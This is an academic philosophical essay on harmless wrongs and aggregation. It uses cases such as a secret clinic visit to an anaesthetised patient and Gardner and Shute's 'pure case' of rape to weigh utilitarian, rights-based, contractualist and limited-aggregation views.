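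When the brain detects a serious threat, it triggers fight, flight or freezing before the person is aware of being afraid. If the person cannot escape, stress hormones keep flowing and may cause lasting changes in the brain. Freedman calls this "threat-circuitry harm". Its effects include disturbed sleep, panic and sudden reactions to a touch or smell. These effects do not depend on what the victim thinks about the event, and the victim cannot reason them away.

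Freedman believes this can happen to someone who was drugged unconscious. She cites a 2002 study by Russell and Curran of 29 survivors of drug-assisted rape, all with extensive and lasting memory loss. Post-traumatic stress disorder was about as common and severe among those who had lost consciousness as among those who had not. In other research, a survivor with no other conscious memory of the attack kept feeling hair on her face and was overwhelmed by a particular smell.

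These findings are good evidence that memory loss does not protect people, but weaker evidence about victims who never find out. The 29 survivors had all come to know or believe that someone had raped them, so some of their symptoms may have come from learning about it. One survivor's reaction to a smell is harder to explain that way. Freedman acknowledges that there are few studies and that nobody has scanned the brains of unconscious people under attack. Some of her argument therefore relies on research showing that animals can detect predators by smell or sound alone. This research makes it plausible that an unconscious person could detect an attack, but it does not establish her claim that anyone in the woman's position will eventually show symptoms.

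Freedman's research suggests that the harm in the clinic case may not be zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that handling leaves a patient with symptoms they cannot explain, and that these symptoms amount to a loss of 5,000 units. The expected loss is then 50 units even if discovery is impossible, and a utilitarian would turn away any crowd that stood to gain less than that in total. Gentle handling of someone's hand may not register as a threat at all, in which case the expected loss would be lower.

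Gardner and Shute could also change their example by stipulating a deeper anaesthetic, or a victim whose brain cannot respond to threats. Freedman considers a victim in a permanent coma and thinks a threat response unlikely. She suspects that such an attack would usually cause physical injury, and that it might be closer to interference with a dead body than to rape. But she allows that without injury it could be a "harmless wronging", so she needs some account of wronging that does not depend on harm.

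Freedman's account needs a right to explain ordinary cases too. She holds that harm to the victim's threat circuitry is what makes rape fundamentally wrong, but notes that an earthquake can cause the same harm without wronging anyone. Rape differs, she says, because wrongful conduct causes the harm. She borrows the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a wrongful harm, which requires both a setback to the victim's interests and the violation of a right. Her account therefore makes the harm much clearer but takes the right for granted.

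### Harms that nobody feels

A more radical reply is that people can suffer harms they never notice. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, whom Freedman quotes, argued that a burglary victim's distress reflects their recognition of a harm they have already suffered, so victims who never realise a burglar has been in the house have suffered it too.

In 1970, Thomas Nagel had made an argument about betrayal with the same structure as Gardner and Shute's. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because being betrayed is bad, and that it would be odd to say betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy. But Nagel used this to conclude that someone whose friends secretly despise them is unfortunate, even if that person lives and dies content. The argument therefore shows at most that something bad happened before the distress. It leaves open whether that was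 a harmless wrong or a harm that nobody felt.

Whether an undiscovered violation harms the victim depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers often follow Derek Parfit in distinguishing theories that equate welfare with pleasure, theories that equate it with satisfied desire, and theories that list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, which benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The table applies these theories to a clinic where discovery is impossible, and its list of goods includes control over one's own body.

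| What makes a life go well | A patient who would have refused | A patient who would not have minded | A patient who will never wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and freedom from pain | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Satisfied desires about one's own life | Loss | No loss | Loss only if earlier wishes still count |
| A list that includes control over one's body | Loss | Probably a loss | Unclear, since the patient has already lost control |

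Parfit explained why a desire theory should be limited to desires about one's own life. If you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope they recover, and never learn that they did, it is hard to believe that their recovery made your life go better. This limit also gives Landsburg part of the distinction he wanted. The patient and the man who hates pornography can be equally upset, but only the patient has a wish about their own life, so only that wish can make a life go worse when other people ignore it.

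The desire theory is less successful at explaining why the patient has a complaint. If patients want strangers kept out because they think such a visit would wrong them, the loss depends on the wrong and cannot explain it. If they simply prefer to keep strangers out, a patient with a mild preference loses very little. A patient who would not have minded loses nothing, even though the staff never asked and would have gone ahead whatever the answer.

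Gardner and Shute were suspicious of attempts to find a harm in the pure case because they thought that calling the woman harmed came close to saying that the attack had defiled her, an idea with an ugly history. That is a fair warning about one way of describing the harm, but a desire theorist can reply that the attack harmed her without making her any less perfect, simply because she would have wanted it not to happen. They also asked what anyone would gain by calling the pure case harmful. One answer is that a utilitarian would gain a great deal, because the theory could then count a loss that the victim never felt.

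Counting this loss would let a utilitarian condemn many secret visits and would bring the theory's verdicts much closer to common sense. But the benefits to a large enough crowd would still outweigh it, just as they would outweigh the value of deciding for oneself in Eyal's argument. Hedonists will also deny that there was any loss.

### Whether the law may forbid a harmless wrong

If the pure case is harmless, it seems to be a problem for Mill's harm principle, since almost nobody wants the law to permit it. Gardner and Shute thought the principle allows a law against harmless acts whenever not having the law would be harmful. Without a law against the pure case, there would be more violations, and people would have good reason to be more afraid. Bird and Edwards later gave much the same defense of outlawing what Ripstein's uninvited sleeper does.

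Spena (2010) objects in *Harmless Rapes* that a ban on pure cases, which harm nobody, has no deterrent effect. These cases by definition never come to light, so nobody can ever be punished for them. Unlike small discharges of waste into a river, they also can't add up to a harm, because each one contributes none.

The point about deterrence is clever but hasty. A man planning such an act does not know that a bus will kill him before he can talk, so a law that covers all rapes may deter him even if nobody would have found out. An exception for undiscovered acts would also be useless to defendants, because they could claim it only after the act had been discovered. Spena recommends describing an act that nobody is likely to discover, rather than one that never comes to light. A ban on such acts could deter people.

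Spena's other objection is more serious. If indirect harm is enough, the law could forbid almost anything that would be harmful if it became common. Gardner thought the harm principle rules out making it a crime to interrupt people in conversation. But life would be noticeably worse if everyone interrupted all the time, so it is hard to see how his version of the principle rules out such a law.

Spena concludes that the puzzle is false because harm, in the sense relevant to Mill's principle, is the infringement of a right, and a rapist always infringes his victim's right to sexual autonomy. On this view the pure case is harmful, and the law may forbid it.

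This may well be the best reading of the principle for lawyers. It helps less with the dispute about the clinic, because if harm is defined as the infringement of a right, it cannot also explain why people have that right. Spena does say that such rights protect interests important enough to justify claims against other people, but redefining "harm" does not show which interest the strangers set back when the patient feels nothing.

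### Use as a mere means

Gardner and Shute explain the wrong using Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, which Nozick also relied on. People use each other as means all the time, as a passenger uses a taxi driver, and this is usually fine, but it is wrong to treat someone as though only their usefulness mattered.

Gardner and Shute argued for this by asking why useful things have value. A hammer is valuable because it is useful to people, and that matters only because people matter. People's value cannot also come from being useful, or the explanation would be circular. Someone who uses a person without respecting this other kind of value treats them as a thing, and the same is true of using someone's body, because the body is part of the person. Gardner and Shute called the wrong in the pure case the "sheer use" of a person.

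They thought that an appeal to ownership of the body gets the explanation backwards. Property matters because people can use it and come to identify with it. Someone whose house has been burgled may feel violated because the house had become an extension of who they are. But a person's body is not an extension of them in this way, since without it there would be no complete person to extend. If bodies are property to be used, the wrongdoer can also argue that the sleeper was not using hers, and the clinic could argue that the patient did not plan to use their hands until noon.

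If the wrong is sheer use, every wrongful trespass should involve use. Douglas's doctor, who secretly gives you a safe vaccine, is a counterexample. The doctor acts for your sake and gains nothing, so it is hard to say that they have used you, yet the injection is a trespass and most people would think they should have asked. Gardner and Shute themselves give a similar example, in which someone who grabs your arm to get your attention commits an assault but does not treat you as an object, because objects have no attention to get.

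A person can also be used without trespass. If the strangers watch the unconscious patient through a window for their own amusement, they use the patient without touching them. The clinic's visitors therefore seem to do two things that can occur separately, touching someone without permission and treating that person as a source of entertainment. The doctor does only the first, which suggests that the right against trespass needs a different basis from the objection to use.

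The word "merely" is also a problem. Suppose the staff estimate the patient's possible suffering, give it full weight and then admit the strangers. A utilitarian could say that they have not treated the patient as a mere tool, since nobody considers a tool's interests. Gardner and Shute would answer that what matters is how the staff treat the patient, whatever they think they are doing. For this answer to be convincing, Gardner and Shute need to explain why weighing someone's interests is not a way of respecting that person.

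Gardner and Shute cannot simply answer that the patient did not consent. On their view, consent permits sheer use, but the use is still sheer use and still objectionable, as they think often happens in prostitution. They hold that rape wrongs its victim because it violates a right to decide, which they call the right to sexual autonomy. Their account of why the patient in particular has a complaint therefore relies on a right much like the one that Quinn and Ripstein defended, while use explains why some infringements are so much worse than others. Gardner later doubted that "sheer use" was exactly the right description, though he still thought it close to the truth.

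### The clothes in the attic

Gardner and Shute also described a burglary with the same features as the pure case. An estate agent with keys to your house goes in while you are on holiday and takes some old clothes from the attic to a charity shop. You had forgotten about the clothes and would never have worn them again. You never find out, and the agent falls under a bus without having told anyone. Gardner and Shute held that the agent had still violated your property right.

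Their explanation is that letting people decide what happens to the things they hold is generally less wasteful than having others judge, case by case, who could use them better. You have a right to the forgotten clothes, whether or not they did anything for you, because your having that right helps to sustain this system, which benefits people in general. A harmless wrong can therefore ultimately be explained by benefits, and a utilitarian will naturally want to extend this explanation to bodies.

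*Response to Bork and Landsburg* (Friedman, 2013) gives an economist's version. Someone picks the lock of Friedman's house while he is away for a few months, lives there, and leaves everything exactly as it was, but misses a video camera on a high shelf. Friedman thinks the law should forbid this because houses need a property rule, under which nobody may use a thing without its owner's permission. Under the alternative, a liability rule, people may impose costs on others but have to pay for the damage, as drivers do after a collision. He prefers a property rule for houses because owners cannot easily identify and sue trespassers, and because the price an owner would accept measures the cost better than a court's guess.

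In the clinic case, suppose 500 strangers would each pay 1 unit to be let in. If the patient would accept 300 units, everyone can gain if the strangers ask. If the patient would want 5,000, the patient's loss would exceed the strangers' gain by 4,500 units, and a rule that requires permission prevents the visit. A court looking for damage afterwards might find none in either case. So a utilitarian has a strong reason to support a rule that strangers must always ask, and to want people to follow it without exception.

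Friedman also offers an economic reason why people should own themselves. If he wants his arm to move, he moves it, while anyone else who owned it would have to spend resources making him move it. This is a reasonable argument against slavery, but it does not apply to the anaesthetised patient, whose arm the staff can move and the patient cannot. A utilitarian would have to add that it is simpler and safer for people to keep authority over their bodies while unconscious, which is very likely true.

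The price patients would ask is also a doubtful guide to the harm of a visit they will never discover. Much of the 5,000 units might be compensation for the misery of having agreed to the visit and knowing it would happen. If the clinic says nothing, that misery never arises. Someone who counts only suffering should therefore think that the price overstates the harm of a secret visit, and that asking patients causes most of the suffering.

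The deeper problem is that one secret exception doesn't damage the system. Other people respect property as much after the estate agent's visit as they did before, and someone gets cheap trousers, so an act utilitarian should approve of what the agent did. Gardner and Shute can say that he wronged the owner because they think that once a good system has given someone a right, violating it wrongs that person. A utilitarian can say the same about the system's rules, but then has to explain, as Smart asked, why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

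Some utilitarians may accept that result for old clothes, but bodies seem different. Gardner's test was whether people are still outraged by an act they know had no consequences, and he thought that nobody is outraged by an inconsequential theft. If a right over one's body existed only to sustain a useful system, a secret visit to the clinic should seem about as bad as the agent's visit to the attic. Most people would probably think the clinic visit worse, though the difference is smaller for a touch on the hand than for the pure case.

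Gardner and Shute gave a similar argument for drawing the line at consent in sexual matters. They thought that letting people control by consent what others do with their bodies is the best way to secure respect for people, even though some will consent to things that degrade them. But the benefit of this system is respect, whereas the main benefit of property is that things are put to good use. A utilitarian who borrows the argument has to replace respect with welfare.

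Gardner and Shute observed that a property system does not need the owner's consent, since officials could transfer things by a fair procedure and the holders would still have a kind of property right. They denied that the same could be true of sexual autonomy. They described the old legal rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife as an attempt to replace her consent with an official procedure, which protected his rights at the expense of hers. A utilitarian can agree that such procedures have been disastrous and that a public scheme for lending out unconscious patients would terrify people. That fear is an excellent reason to reject a public scheme, but a clinic that kept its scheme secret would not cause it.

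## Whether the pleasures of the many count, and whether they add up

When the patient never learns of the visit, the total includes only the strangers' pleasure. An objector who finds no loss to weigh against it can still argue that pleasure in a violation is worth nothing, or that the strangers' pleasures are worth something but do not add up to a reason for using the patient.

### Pleasure in a violation

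Some of the strangers may come because the patient has not agreed, and would lose interest if they learned otherwise. Many people would give their enjoyment no weight, and G. E. Moore had held that some pleasures are bad in themselves, whatever they lead to. Smart disagreed with both views. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* he imagined a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted by the thought. Smart thought this universe was better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary pain, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt.

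Smart admitted that the sadist is repugnant, but he thought he could explain why. Someone who got an electric shock in childhood whenever they tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting. Similarly, we recoil from sadists because in our world they almost always hurt people.

Because the example has no victim, it tests only whether the sadist's state of mind is bad. One can agree with Smart about that and still deny that such a pleasure helps to justify doing something to a real person. The blog post *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011) defends roughly this combination. It holds that no preference is immoral in itself, not even a preference for torturing children, but that nobody may satisfy that preference if real children would suffer.

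The American philosopher John Rawls went further. He objected that if people enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian has to weigh their enjoyment along with everyone else's, and can refuse them only because discrimination does more harm than good. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls instead asked which principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought they would choose equal liberty and agree in advance not to press claims that conflict with it. Someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty therefore has "no claim whatever to this enjoyment". Rawls held more generally that interests have no value if satisfying them requires violating justice, so they cannot outweigh it.

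This rule covers more than malicious pleasures. If the clinic's visits violate a principle of justice, the pleasure of a stranger who simply likes the feel of hands and means no disrespect doesn't count either. But Rawls designed his principles for a society's main institutions, and anyone who applies the rule to the clinic has to explain first why the visit is unjust.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi tried to find utilitarian grounds for excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total. He thought that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. On his view, a sadist still belongs to the moral community, except for the sadistic part of their personality.

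Other philosophers reduce the value of some pleasures without excluding them. Fred Feldman, for example, has proposed adjusting a pleasure's value according to how much the person deserves it, or how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. To compare these views, suppose that 20,000 strangers enjoy the fact that the patient has not agreed.

| Value of each stranger's pleasure | Total with a 1% chance of discovery | Total if discovery is impossible |
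|---|---|---|
| 1 (Smart) | +19,900 | +20,000 |
| 0.1 (reduced because undeserved) | +1,900 | +2,000 |
| 0 (Harsanyi) | −100 | 0 |
| −1 (Moore) | −20,100 | −20,000 |

If the strangers' pleasure counts for less, a large enough crowd can still outweigh the patient's suffering. If it counts for nothing, the visit is wrong whenever the patient might suffer, no matter how many strangers come. But if the patient cannot find out, excluding the pleasure makes the total zero, so admitting the strangers is no worse than sending them away, and only Moore's view condemns the visit.

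We can exclude the pleasure of an ordinary sadist without already knowing which acts are wrong, because we can recognise a desire for someone to suffer without believing in rights. But in the secret clinic nobody suffers. The strangers enjoy the lack of consent, and to call this malicious we have to say why consent matters when nobody is hurt. Moore's followers think the pleasure is bad because of its object, so they have the same problem. Appealing to what the strangers deserve does not avoid it either. If they deserve less pleasure because they are cruel people, we should also discount their enjoyment of a concert.

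Harsanyi had a partial answer. He measured well-being by what people prefer, so a stranger who wants to defy the patient's wishes wants the patient to lose something. On this view, as on any theory based on desires, only patients who would have refused lose anything. Harsanyi also knew his list was incomplete. He thought a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major advance for utilitarians, and that nobody had yet produced one.

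### The transmitter room

The pleasures of innocent strangers are harder to exclude. Suppose they simply like hands, and the clinic has told them all that the patient agreed. A critic who condemns the visit without appealing to a right then has to deny that the strangers' pleasures add up.

The best-known example comes from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has fallen on his arm. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thought they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

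In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Bertram (2006) quoted this passage and doubted that most people shared Scanlon's conviction. One reader objected that Jones is suffering a harm, whereas the viewers would only miss a benefit. Many people think it more important to prevent harm than to provide benefits, which may explain some of the reaction to the case. To test this explanation, we can suppose that the interruption would give every viewer a slight headache. Anyone who would still rescue Jones at once must be relying on something other than this distinction.

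Scanlon's explanation is that we should be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects, and that people can object to a principle only because of how it would affect their own lives. Jones can object to an hour of agony. Each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, but nobody can object on behalf of all the viewers, because no one person misses all that football. Jones therefore has the strongest objection, and adding more viewers does not change this.

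A patient who is certain to find out likewise has a far stronger objection than any one stranger, so the staff should refuse whether there are ten strangers or ten billion. This argument does not assume any right over the body. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, insists that it must not, because he wants to explain what rights are and why they matter. Telling people that they must leave a man's organs alone because he has a right to them would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

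The argument is less clear when the patient probably will not find out. If the chance of discovery is only 1 in 20,000, a single stranger's pleasure exceeds the patient's expected loss. But in a million such visits, each to a different patient, about 50 patients will find out and lose 10,000 units each. Some contractualists compare the objections people have beforehand and would permit the visits, while others compare what people end up suffering and would not. The second approach protects patients better, but it makes it hard to justify letting people drive, since someone is almost certain to be killed.

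Comparing people one at a time also does not protect the victim when a single beneficiary would gain more than the victim loses. Derek Parfit argued this with a case in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. If we compare only their losses, Grey seems to have a duty to give up the organ, but most people do not believe this.

Scanlon replies that a principle affects people beyond a single case. If everyone had to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more from it, White could in turn have to give up Grey's organ to someone in greater need. White therefore has less reason to want the principle, and everyone has a reason to want secure possession of their organs. Scanlon thinks this is enough to permit Grey to refuse, though he accepts that others may disagree.

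This is a plausible way to derive something like a right over one's organs from each person's interests. It works less well for a secret touch, because a rule allowing such touching would disturb people's lives much less than a rule allowing their kidneys to be taken. Scanlon acknowledges that including such general effects makes his theory less clear and perhaps less explanatory. He now thinks his original formulation has serious problems, but he still defends the underlying idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to one another.

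### Whether the boundaries between people matter

Taurek rejected addition more completely than Scanlon did. Suppose the tide is about to cover two islands, one with a single person on it and the other with two, and you have time to reach only one island. According to the website Politika, the utilitarian answer is to save the two. Taurek would toss a coin, because each person stands to lose only their own life. The same reasoning rules out adding up the pleasures in the clinic case, because 20,000 people each get one unit of pleasure and nobody gets the total.

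Rawls tried to explain why people make what he saw as the mistake of adding up different people's gains and losses. We sensibly accept some pain now for greater benefits later. He thought that utilitarians apply the same principle to society by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own. All the gains and losses then seem to belong to one life, and the spectator weighs them as a prudent person would. Rawls concluded that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

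Smart replied by asking why the distinction should matter. If it is rational for me to endure the dentist's drill to avoid a toothache, why is it not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones, if that is the only way to spare Robinson a toothache? He pointed out that we make such choices in war, mining and the fight against disease. He conceded that this was only a rhetorical objection to Rawls. The obvious answer is that the person in pain at the dentist also gets the benefit, whereas Jones gets nothing.

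Utilitarians answer that caring about other people means accepting some costs for their benefit. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner quote Hare's argument that equal concern requires giving equal weight to everyone's interests. They add that nobody could reasonably expect a veto over every policy that costs them something. Even many people who reject utilitarianism support taxing the rich to help the poor.

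Taxation is a poor analogy for the clinic, however. A hundred pounds may matter much more to the poor person who receives it than to the rich person who pays it, so one can often justify the tax by comparing two individuals. Justifying taking 10,000 units from one patient to give 1 unit each to a crowd requires adding across people, and someone can support taxation without accepting that kind of addition.

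A better argument is based on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Suppose you have an equal chance of being any of the 20,001 people in a clinic with 20,000 strangers and one patient who is certain to find out. Your expected gain is (20,000 − 10,000) ÷ 20,001, or about half a unit. If you cared only about your own well-being and did not mind risk, you would let the clinic go ahead. Chappell and Meissner mention this kind of argument as a reply to Nozick's complaint that victims get nothing in return. But the patient never had the chance to accept or refuse this gamble, and other people gain from it. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, but he assumed they would reject the principle of utility.

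A different objection is that the sum makes no sense. Economists often measure how much people want things by the gambles they would accept. This measure leaves the zero point and the size of the unit arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Why I am not a utilitarian* argues that we therefore cannot add one person's units to another's, any more than we could add temperatures from two different scales. If so, we cannot meaningfully say that the patient loses 10,000 units and each stranger gains 1.

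Harsanyi replied that we compare people's feelings all the time, for example when deciding which member of the family most needs food. We assume that other people would react much as we do if they had our tastes and upbringing. Without that assumption, we would have little reason to believe that they have feelings. This reply seems good enough for the clinic, where nobody doubts that the patient's horror is worse than a stranger's disappointment. Critics of adding also need such comparisons. Scanlon, for example, cannot say that Jones has the strongest objection without comparing Jones with the viewers.

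### Limited aggregation

Most people find Taurek's coin toss hard to accept when one side has many more lives to save. They may also think that saving enough people from losing their legs matters more than saving one life, but that no number of headaches could outweigh a life. Philosophers call the view that fits all these judgments "limited aggregation". On this view, a large loss can be outweighed only by losses or gains of comparable size.

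Frances Kamm imagined a rescuer who can either save one person's life, or save a second person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thought the sore throat should make no difference. If it decided the matter, the first person would lose an equal chance of rescue for the sake of something trivial. Alex Voorhoeve later proposed that a smaller claim is relevant when the person who has it could permissibly attend to it instead of helping the person with the larger claim. For example, I may save my own leg instead of a stranger's life, but I may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

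Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. If the patient is certain to lose 10,000 units, only people who would gain at least 100 units have relevant claims, so no number of strangers who gain 1 unit each can justify the visit. But three people who would each gain 5,000 units could, because their claims are relevant and add up to 15,000.

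The protection also depends on how likely the patient is to find out. If the chance is 1%, the patient's expected loss is 100 units, and a stranger's single unit is just large enough to count. On a version of the view that compares expected losses, 101 strangers would then outweigh the patient. A theory on which no crowd can outweigh a harm that is sure to happen may therefore allow a small crowd to outweigh a risk of the same harm.

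A well-known problem arises when there are three groups. Suppose that we can help only one of these groups:

| Group | People | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 50 | 500 | 25,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000,000 |

If we compare two groups at a time, we should help B rather than A, and C rather than B. But we should help A rather than C, because a loss of 10 is too small to count against a loss of 10,000. So no choice is best. We could instead ignore every claim that is irrelevant to the strongest one, and so help B. But if someone else then rescues A, we should switch from B to C, although nothing about either group has changed. Van Gils concludes in a thesis on contractualism that any version of this view works only with one or two groups. Van Gils recommends a different theory, even though that theory does not support Scanlon's judgment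 about Jones.

Limited aggregation also has trouble with very long lives. Suppose one stranger will live for a trillion years and get a tiny pleasure each morning from remembering the patient's hand. Anyone who adds up gains within a life, as Rawls allows, has to say this stranger's claim is far larger than the patient's. Limited aggregation then favours the stranger, who is much like a utility monster, although the stranger's gain at any moment is no greater than a crowd member's.

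Parfit's best-known argument against such views involves repeated choices. It seems plausible that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. But if a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each member, always choosing the year would give everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes would give everyone about two, because a year is about half a million minutes.

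The same thing happens with the clinic. Suppose that each of 20,001 people in a town takes one turn as the patient, while all the others visit. Each person loses 10,000 units once and gains 1 unit 20,000 times, so everyone ends up 10,000 units better off than if no one had visited. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner add that the value of one choice does not depend on whether people make the others. If all the visits together are worth having, each must be worth having on average.

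This is a strong argument about value but a weaker justification for using the patient. In the full round of visits, every resident gets back more than they lose, so each has a good reason to agree. In the Audience case there is only one visit, and the patient gets nothing from it. Someone who takes the boundaries between people seriously will say this difference is what matters.

Parfit also offered an explanation of the transmitter room that keeps addition. Jones is much worse off than the viewers, and perhaps benefits matter more to people who are worse off. If we count the patient's loss ten times over for this reason, the clinic needs more than 100,000 strangers instead of 10,000. This view is close to what many people think about Jones, except that a large enough audience would still justify leaving him there. It also makes the patient's protection depend on how well the patient's life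 is going. If the patient is rich and happy and the strangers are lonely, their pleasures may count for more than the patient's loss.

### A chain of small steps

Defenders of addition have an argument that does not depend on any single example. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, gives a current version in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026). The post starts with one person being tortured, then compares this with imperceptibly milder pain inflicted on 100,000 times as many people. The second case seems worse. If we repeat the change often enough, we eventually reach a vast number of people who each get a speck of dust in the eye. If every step makes things worse, the specks are worse than the torture.

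The argument needs two premises. The first, which the author calls "Replacement", is that making a pain slightly milder but giving it to far more people makes things worse. The second, "Transitivity", is that if one outcome is worse than another, and that one is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. In the author's hot water version, it is worse for 100 people to be boiled at 199.99 degrees than for one to be boiled at 200, and worse again for 10,000 to be boiled at 199.98. Continuing this way eventually leads to water that is only slightly too warm.

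In the clinic case, the chain would begin with one patient's horror and end with a great many slight annoyances. To finish the argument, a utilitarian also has to assume that missing a small pleasure is as bad as having a small annoyance. The Crooked Timber reader who distinguished harms from missed benefits would reject that assumption.

Rejecting Replacement means accepting that, at some point on the scale, an undetectable reduction in pain matters more than any increase in the number of people who suffer. One reader of the post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted this, arguing that a speck and torture activate different nerve fibres and different circuits in the brain. The reader compared this to the way a single gamma ray can dislodge an electron when a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot. This may be a good reason to doubt that specks add up to torture, but it is less convincing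 for the hot water. Warmth presumably becomes pain at some temperature, but that temperature is well below the one at which pain becomes agony.

Supporters of limited aggregation can instead accept every step and reject the conclusion. On their view, the pains in neighbouring steps are close enough for numbers to count, but those at the two ends are not. This conflicts with Transitivity and produces the same kind of circle as the three groups in the table. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people with circular preferences would pay a little to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up with what they started with and less money. Defenders can avoid this, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that their ways of doing so make the value of a swap depend on past choices or later offers, neither of which seems relevant.

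The author also borrows an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose we could either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or take a chance at preventing a single case of torture, a chance so small that we could try billions of times without success. It seems better to prevent the stubbed toes. But if we make the same choice in enough separate places, we will have prevented a vast number of stubbed toes and allowed someone to be tortured.

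Suppose that in the Audience case a stranger's small pleasure can justify a one-in-a-billion chance that the patient finds out. A billion such visits would please a billion strangers and probably leave at least one patient horrified. If each visit was justified, it is hard to see what was wrong with all of them together. Someone who refuses to add up pleasures can reply that no patient faced more than a tiny risk. That reply is reasonable, but it requires judging each patient's objection by the risk they faced beforehand, which gives up the better protection for the 50 patients in the earlier example.

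The blogger finally argues that our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, since people offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. That is a good reason to distrust our reaction to infinitely many specks. It has less force against someone who objects to the clinic when there are 10,001 strangers, because people can picture a stadium crowd of that size.

Even if the chain of small steps succeeds, it shows only which outcome is worse. The author notes that several philosophers with no sympathy for utilitarianism, including Huemer, agree about the specks. They can hold that enough small pleasures are worth more than one person's suffering and still deny that the staff may use the patient to produce them. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Taurek and Scanlon than to Nozick or Thomson.

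### Suffering that nothing can offset

Some people who accept that pleasures and pains add up across people think that happiness cannot make up for suffering. Karl Popper suggested that we should care more about reducing misery than about increasing happiness. Smart called this theory "negative utilitarianism" in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. He doubted that many people would accept it because, as his brother R. N. Smart had pointed out, it seems to justify a benevolent tyrant painlessly destroying the world to prevent all future misery.

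For a negative utilitarian, the strangers' pleasure has no weight against the patient's suffering. Running the clinic is therefore wrong if there is any chance that the patient will find out, even if the chance is 1 in 20,000 and there are a billion strangers. No other view in this section that counts only well-being protects the patient so firmly against small risks. But if visiting relieves suffering, such as one unit of loneliness for each stranger, a large enough crowd again outweighs the patient.

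A more moderate view holds that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the most extreme kind. Its defenders ask us to imagine someone who will live everyone's life in turn and who cares only about their own pleasure and pain. They argue that if this person would not accept seventy years of the worst conceivable torture for any amount of happiness, then no amount of happiness elsewhere can justify the torture.

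On one view, no amount of ordinary happiness can offset suffering that is intense enough. Standard expected value theory does not allow this, because it assumes that we can always compensate for a bad outcome by making it unlikely enough. Defenders of the view reject that assumption, and can do so without having circular preferences. Critics object that one tiny increase in pain cannot suddenly make it impossible to offset. Defenders reply that there is no sudden jump, because the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches a certain intensity. They admit that the exact intensity is somewhat arbitrary, and they accept that any chance of suffering that intense, however small, outweighs any amount of ordinary happiness.

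The horror of a patient who learns of the clinic is probably not extreme enough to count. If it were, this view would condemn the clinic whenever discovery was possible. If the patient cannot find out and suffers in no other way, there is no suffering to offset. A negative utilitarian then has no reason either to admit the strangers or to turn them away, while someone who thinks only that pleasure cannot offset extreme suffering will add up the pleasures as usual and admit them.

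### Wrongdoers as the many

The comparison of torture with dust specks comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posed it in 2007 on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse.

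In a later discussion on LessWrong, one user replaced the many people who get dust specks in their eyes with ten would-be rapists. An all-knowing being guarantees that the ten would suffer more from being stopped than their victim would from the attack. The user claimed not to know the answer to either case, but asked those who had chosen torture over specks whether they would let the attack happen. The user argued that if total suffering decides what to do, it should not matter who suffers.

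One person said yes, reasoning that it is better for one person to suffer than for ten to suffer. Another agreed that one should choose whatever the being said was best, but thought no real attack could have this result. A third said the wrongdoers' satisfaction need not count in their favour, and suggested that it could count against them, much as Moore thought. Others took the case as a reason to reject utilitarianism.

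The most careful reply was that Yudkowsky's example tests whether people can grasp an enormous number, whereas in the new case anyone can compare ten people with one. The victim was more like someone facing Nozick's utility monster. People also dislike rewarding those who enjoy doing wrong, which affects their judgment of this case but not of the specks. The user who had posed the case answered that the same people would still refuse if the ten were increased to 3^^^3.

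If every kind of frustration counts equally, a utilitarian who chooses torture over specks must give the same answer in both cases. But refusing in the second case does not show that suffering fails to add up across people, because the person may think that these sufferers have no claim at all. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare two cases in which 3^^^3 people each suffer as little as a speck would hurt, and which differ only in whether those people are innocent. Someone who refuses in both cases objects to adding suffering across people, while someone who refuses only when the people are not innocent objects to including their suffering in the total, and Harsanyi's exclusion would satisfy that objection.

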